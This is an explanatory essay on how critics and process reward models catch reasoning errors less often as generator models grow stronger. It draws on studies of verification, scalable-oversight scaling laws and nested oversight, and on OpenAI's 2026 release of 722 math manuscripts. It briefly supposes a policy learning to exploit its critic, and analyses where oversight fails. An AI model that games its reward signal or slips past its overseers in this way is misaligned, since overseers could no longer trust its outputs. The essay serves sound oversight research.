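Retraining the critic helps only if it can learn to recognize the errors it missed. This may get harder as the policy improves, because a better reasoner makes fewer mistakes but also different ones. The policy's errors can become harder to catch even if it is never trained against the critic.

### Fifteen models judge one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both a *generator*, which writes solutions, and a generative critic. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 on mathematics, 1,196 on knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language.

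Each generator wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The critics judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four correct and four incorrect where possible. A critic received the problem and the whole solution before giving its verdict. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if some of its steps were invalid.

The researchers measured the critic's *acceptance rate*, the share of correct solutions it accepts, separately from its *rejection rate*, the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between them. If 90% of a generator's solutions are correct, a critic that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a rejection rate of zero.

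The problems that stronger generators get wrong are also harder, which could distort the comparison. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per problem from each generator.

Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and rose towards 100% as the generators got stronger, while rejection rates fell steeply. In mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and with nearly all the critics. It also held in a later test with a 235-billion-parameter model, and when the critic was prompted to check step by step or to solve the problem first.

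The table shows how much those two rejection rates matter by applying them to invented error rates. In this example, the critic accepts all correct work.

| Generator | Wrong solutions per 100 | Wrong solutions the critic accepts | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 16 | 24% |
| Stronger | 20 | 17 | 17% |

The stronger generator makes 60% fewer errors than the weaker one, but the critic misses about the same number from each. Filtering halves the weaker generator's error rate but hardly changes the stronger one's.

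The drop from 68% to 17% may have occurred partly because the critic and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and related models tend to share mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because critics from other families showed the same trend.

Some of the reference answers could also be wrong. If a benchmark lists the wrong answer to a problem, every generator that solves it correctly is marked wrong, so these problems are likely to survive the filter. When a strong generator's answer is marked wrong for this reason, the critic is right to accept it. But if the critic really caught 68% of errors from both generators, three quarters of the stronger generator's "wrong" solutions would have to be correct for the measured rate to fall to 17%, which seems far too many.

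### Mistakes that fit together

Zhou and colleagues think that weak generators make errors that are easy to detect. In one of their examples, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of them picks 2. It then added the probability of that case to the probabilities of the even cases, got 1, and wrote that the sum could never be odd. (The correct answer is 13/18.) A critic can reject this solution without solving the problem, because the solution contradicts itself.

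Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as the missed case in the division by x − 2, and then reason consistently from it. Nothing later in the solution conflicts with the mistake, so the critic has to notice what is missing.

To test the explanation on a larger scale, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to look for surface errors in 98,782 incorrect solutions. They counted self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and solutions that never gave an answer. Such errors became less common as the generators got stronger. GPT-4.1-mini may miss slips in polished work, so the true decline could be smaller than measured.

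Earlier studies suggested that fixed critics rely heavily on whether the parts of a solution agree. If so, this would explain why they do so badly with generators whose errors are consistent.

### Critics that solve the problem themselves

In principle, a critic can check a solution it couldn't have written. But Zhou and colleagues found that their critics often worked out their own answer and compared it with the generator's.

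In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each color, with the same five colors in both bags. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, which then holds six balls, two of them the same color. Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match if he picks either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model gave this answer, but GPT-4o, the critic, wrongly calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake like this one in solving the problem.

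Harder problems lowered acceptance rates but had no consistent effect on rejection rates. Whether errors went undetected therefore depended more on the strength of the generator than on the difficulty of the problem.

Skill at solving problems helps a critic only up to a point, because a model can know the right method and still miss a flaw in another solution. The researchers scored critics by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the rate at which a critic accepts correct reasoning and the rate at which it rejects flawed reasoning. Guessing scores 0.5. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored about 0.7 as critics. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their scores as critics differed by about 0.1.

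A stronger critic also adds least when the generator is strong, which is where it would be most useful. When Zhou and colleagues used critics to filter solutions from strong generators, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B each raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, while weaker generators gained more. On one set of 181 problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

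Critics that reason at length may do better. Two Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode still rejected a smaller share of errors when the generator was stronger, but their rejection rates seem to have fallen less than those of the ordinary critics. All of the critics were general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, with no special training as critics, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the best critics of late 2026 would perform.

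### Better reasoning and training pressure

Nobody trained these generators against these critics, so greater ability alone made their errors harder to see. Training against a critic can add to the effect. So if a critic catches a smaller share of a policy's errors after training, the policy may have learned to exploit the critic, or it may simply have become a better reasoner. Wang and colleagues suggested the second explanation when their Math-Shepherd critic stopped beating a majority vote.

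Training a second policy on known answers alone can separate the two causes. In this invented example, the critic catches 80% of surface errors and 10% of consistent errors.

| Policy | Surface errors per 100 solutions | Consistent errors per 100 solutions | Share of errors the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 66% |
| Trained on known answers | 5 | 8 | 37% |
| Trained against the critic | 1 | 12 | 15% |

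Of the 51-point drop between the first and last rows, 29 points also occur without the critic, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the effect of training against it. Comparing the two trained policies works only if they are about equally accurate, as they are here, because otherwise they would also differ in ability.

Rahman and colleagues trained both kinds of policy, so they would only have needed to run their critic on wrong solutions from each.

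### Process rewards for reasoning models

PRMs also work less well with stronger models. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used PRMs to guide seven language models as they solved problems. Some were instruction-tuned mathematical models, which normally write a direct solution. Others were reasoning models, which write at length as they try ideas, reconsider them and start again. The PRMs helped the instruction-tuned models but did not help the reasoning models, and sometimes made them worse.

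This fits the results from Zhou and colleagues, but style may be the cause. Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a Qwen PRM and found that 80% of the reasoning features they analyzed responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation. Reasoning models' output also contains comments on the reasoning itself, such as "wait, that can't be right", that ordinary solutions lack. A PRM trained on tidy solutions has little basis for scoring these comments.

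The 80% figure counts features and doesn't measure how much of the score depends on them. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions, a Qwen PRM's scores barely changed, although those edits affected wording more than layout.

Backtracking creates another difficulty. Suppose a model makes a wrong step and corrects it two lines later. A PRM may correctly score the wrong step 0.1, but if the solution's score is its lowest step score, a sound solution gets 0.1. Training on that score would make the policy less likely to write down ideas that might fail, even if it goes on to correct them.

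Researchers could separate the effect of a reasoning model's style from the effect of its strength by rewriting its outputs as plain solutions, with the mathematics unchanged, and scoring them again with the PRM. If the PRM then ranked the solutions well, style was the main problem. If it still accepted the wrong ones, the errors themselves were hard to detect.

### Is checking a step easier than finding it?

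Some researchers expect step-by-step supervision to work even when the policy is much stronger than its critic. The argument goes like this:

1. A long solution divides into short steps.
2. Checking a step takes less ability than finding it.
3. If every step is valid, the solution is valid.
4. So a critic can supervise a policy whose solutions it could never have produced.

Factoring illustrates the second premise. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. The Lean kernel is a more relevant example, since it checks proofs that models find but can't find them itself.

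*Easy-to-hard generalization* is a way to build critics on this principle. People can reliably label solutions to easy problems, so developers train a critic on those labels and then use it on harder problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) does this with critics that judge steps, final answers or both, and uses them to rank a policy's solutions or to train the policy. The paper reports that these critics generalize to harder problems better than more basic methods do. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), many researchers have also shown that feedback from small, specialized critics can improve a strong model in some way. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, a critic with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute eventually became hard to fool on grade-school problems.

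The results from Zhou and colleagues partly support this view. Their critics didn't consistently catch fewer errors on harder problems, which is encouraging for a critic that moves from easy problems to hard ones. But errors from stronger generators were harder to catch, and a policy becomes a stronger generator as it learns to solve harder problems. A critic that copes with harder problems can therefore still miss the errors of a better policy.

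Even a critic that checks steps well needs a very high detection rate on long proofs. Suppose a proof has 500 steps, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. About 39% of such proofs contain an error. If a critic catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a valid one, 5% of the proofs it accepts contain an error. If it catches half of the wrong steps, that share rises to 22%.

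### Faults that belong to no single step

The opposing view is that checking each step separately misses faults in the argument as a whole. Consider a "proof" that every whole number equals the next one. Suppose k = k + 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives k + 1 = k + 2. So if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next, and by induction it holds for all of them. The algebra is valid, but the proof fails because it never shows that the claim holds for a starting number. Most critics would probably catch this familiar trick, but a missing case in the middle of a 50-page argument is much harder to notice.

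According to this argument, the critic's limit then becomes the policy's limit. In the problem about Alice and Bob, a policy trained against GPT-4o's verdict would lose reward for giving the right answer, 1/3. If GPT-4o accepted its own answer, 1/5, the policy would learn to give that instead.

Usually the effect would be weaker. With a critic that only accepts or rejects, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions is

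acceptance rate − (1 − rejection rate)

If a critic accepts 95% of correct steps and rejects 68% of incorrect ones, its acceptance rates for the two differ by 0.63. If it rejects only 17% of incorrect steps, the difference falls to 0.12, the same as if a perfect critic's verdicts were reversed at random 44% of the time. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, so a policy could stop improving without exploiting the critic.

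A policy doesn't always inherit its supervisor's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* describes research on *weak-to-strong generalization*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers fine-tune a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it can become more capable than the weaker model.

Whether the weak model's errors are random or systematic should matter here too. If a random 20% of its labels are wrong, the rest still point to the right rule, so a strong student can learn it and outperform its teacher. If the weak model consistently accepts one kind of faulty step, its labels give the student no evidence that anything is wrong, though the student might still reject the step because of what it learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning is riskier than fine-tuning on fixed labels because the policy writes its own solutions and can produce more of whatever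 the critic wrongly accepts.

The two views differ over the assumption that checks within the critic's ability are enough to determine whether a whole solution is valid. Lean makes this true by requiring every inference and every case to be in a form the kernel can check. The assumption may not hold for an informal proof, because the policy decides how much to put into each step and what to leave out. For example, the policy may write "It is easy to see that the other cases are similar" as a single step that would take the critic twenty pages to check.

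Developers could train the critic to reject any step it can't confirm, which would push the policy to write smaller steps. But the critic would also reject correct work that it couldn't confirm. Zhou and colleagues' data can't show whether this would work, since their critics judged whole solutions. A better test would measure whether a weaker critic's rejection rate recovers as a strong model expands its wrong solutions into smaller and smaller steps.

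Another option is to keep the critic and the policy equally strong, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does by starting the policy from the critic's weights. However, this makes the two more likely to share blind spots.

### How oversight scales

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) makes this disagreement measurable by treating oversight as a game between two models of different ability and giving each an Elo score, as in chess. A model's score in a particular game rises with its general ability, but only within a range. Below that range the model can't play the game at all, and above it extra ability no longer helps.

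*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* models oversight as a game between players of unequal capability. It first tests this model on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, and then fits scaling laws for four oversight games called Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. The fitted curves have flat stretches where more general capability barely changes how well a player does. These resemble the results from Zhou and colleagues, whose critics gained little from extra solving ability on hard problems.

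The paper also studies *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The authors work out when this succeeds and how many levels are best. A simplified example shows why the number matters. Under the standard Elo formula, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((g − a)/400))

where g is the stronger model's lead in Elo points and a is the advantage that the task itself gives to the overseer, for instance because checking is easier than finding. Suppose the total lead is 800 points, the levels divide it equally, and every level has to succeed.

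| Levels | Overall success, a = 400 | Overall success, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Adding levels to a chain of overseers narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it checks, but this helps only if overseers have a built-in advantage, and only until the risk from the extra levels outweighs the benefit. Without that advantage, extra levels make things worse. The case for these chains therefore also depends on whether checking an answer is easier than finding one, and by how much, which someone has to measure for each task.

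The calculation assumes that the levels fail independently, which they won't if the models share a blind spot. An Elo score can't reveal a shared blind spot, because it's a single number for a critic's ability and doesn't show which errors the critic misses. The games also don't involve training a policy against the overseer.

### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new results and says the company will keep improving how it presents such work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

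About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI says that some of the unformalized results could contain problems, and it promises to fix them quickly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and, according to Retraction Watch, revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on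 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

A sign error is a local mistake that a careful step-level critic should catch. That counts somewhat against the idea that a strong model's remaining errors are all global. But reviewers find the easy errors first, so the ones they found on the first day are a poor sample of those that remain. For the same reason, we can't estimate the error rate from three withdrawals out of 722. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

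Accurate checking is especially important when results are chosen from thousands of attempts. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 open problems and writes false proofs for the rest. If a check accepts all the correct proofs and 1% of the false ones, it passes 337 proofs, of which 37 (11%) are false. The published accounts don't show how OpenAI screened its results, or whether it trained the model against a learned critic. The release therefore illustrates how hard it is to check a strong model, but it doesn't show how training pressure affects the model's errors.

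Weaker critics have struggled with the papers so far. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. The article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one prominent proof "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell from that verdict alone whether the model was right or had rejected a valid proof that it couldn't follow, as GPT-4o did with the two bags.

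Formal proofs reduce the problem but don't remove it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean hasn't checked the proof that mathematicians are trying to read.
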